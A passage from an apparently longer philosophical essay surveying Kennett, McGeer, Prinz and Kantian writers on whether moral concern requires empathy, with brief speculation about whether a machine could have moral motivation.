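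In *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett argues that the moral thinking of autistic people supports Kant's account of moral agency over Hume's, because they can be moved by reasons more than by empathy. She notes that people often explain psychopaths' amorality by their lack of empathy. Writers have often said that autistic people lack empathy too, yet many autistic people are conscientious. They may have to work out what others need by explicit reasoning, but once they know, they treat those needs as reasons to act.

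Victoria McGeer accepts much of this description but disagrees about what it shows. In "Varieties of Moral Agency" (2008), she argues that autistic people's moral concern often comes from a strong desire for order. Someone may hate to see a rule broken or a person treated inconsistently, which is a feeling even if it isn't empathy. McGeer distinguishes three sources of moral concern: care for other people, concern about one's place in society, and a wish to find order and meaning in the world. She thinks most people draw on all three, in different proportions.

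Both arguments assume that autistic people have little empathy, which the evidence about alexithymia makes doubtful. If many of the people Kennett describes felt concern for others all along, their cases can't show that reason alone is enough. They also have bodies that can be hurt. Still, her examples make it harder to insist that all good people must be moved in the same way.

McGeer's proposal suggests that a machine could want its conduct to be consistent. Such a machine might refuse to treat the cook worse than any other patient. But an official who applies a cruel law with perfect consistency has the same passion for order, so the machine would also need a reason to count people's suffering when it decided which rules to follow.

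The philosopher Jesse Prinz agrees with Hume that morality depends on emotion but denies that it depends on empathy. In "Is Empathy Necessary for Morality?" (2011), he points out that people condemn acts that have no obvious victim to empathise with, such as evading taxes or desecrating a grave. Someone whose wallet has been stolen also knows the theft was wrong without empathising with anybody. Prinz thinks moral judgments depend instead on anger, disgust, guilt and shame. He adds that psychopaths have weak emotions of several kinds, so their indifference to morality needn't come from a lack of empathy in particular.

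On this view, a machine could have moral concern without shared suffering, but it would need emotions of its own. That makes the body relevant again, because Prinz argues in *Gut Reactions* (2004) that emotions are perceptions of changes in the body. But he allows for something like Damasio's as-if loop, in which the brain simulates those changes. A model of a body might therefore be enough for a machine, if Prinz would count the resulting state as an emotion.

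Kantians disagree about how much feeling a good person needs. Dineen (2018), in *Kant, Emotion and Autism*, notes that modern Kantians often respond to the charge that Kant's theory is cold by giving emotion a role in it. *Compassionate and Cognitively Diverse* argues that certain feelings are not strictly necessary for Kantian virtue, so some neurodiverse people can meet Kant's standard even though they would fall short of Aristotle's. *A Kantian Ethic of Care?* similarly describes a duty to care that doesn't demand particular emotions and that limits how much carers must sacrifice.

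In 1976 the philosopher Michael Stocker made the best-known case against relying on duty. In his example, a friend visits you in hospital, and when you thank her, she says she came because it was the right thing to do. Most people would be disappointed. A Kantian can reply that her duty is to make your recovery one of her own aims, so she does come for your sake. This would count as empathic concern, though it may not satisfy you. The cook would probably rather have a nurse who was fond of him, but he might be glad she also had a sense of duty if he had been rude to her all week.
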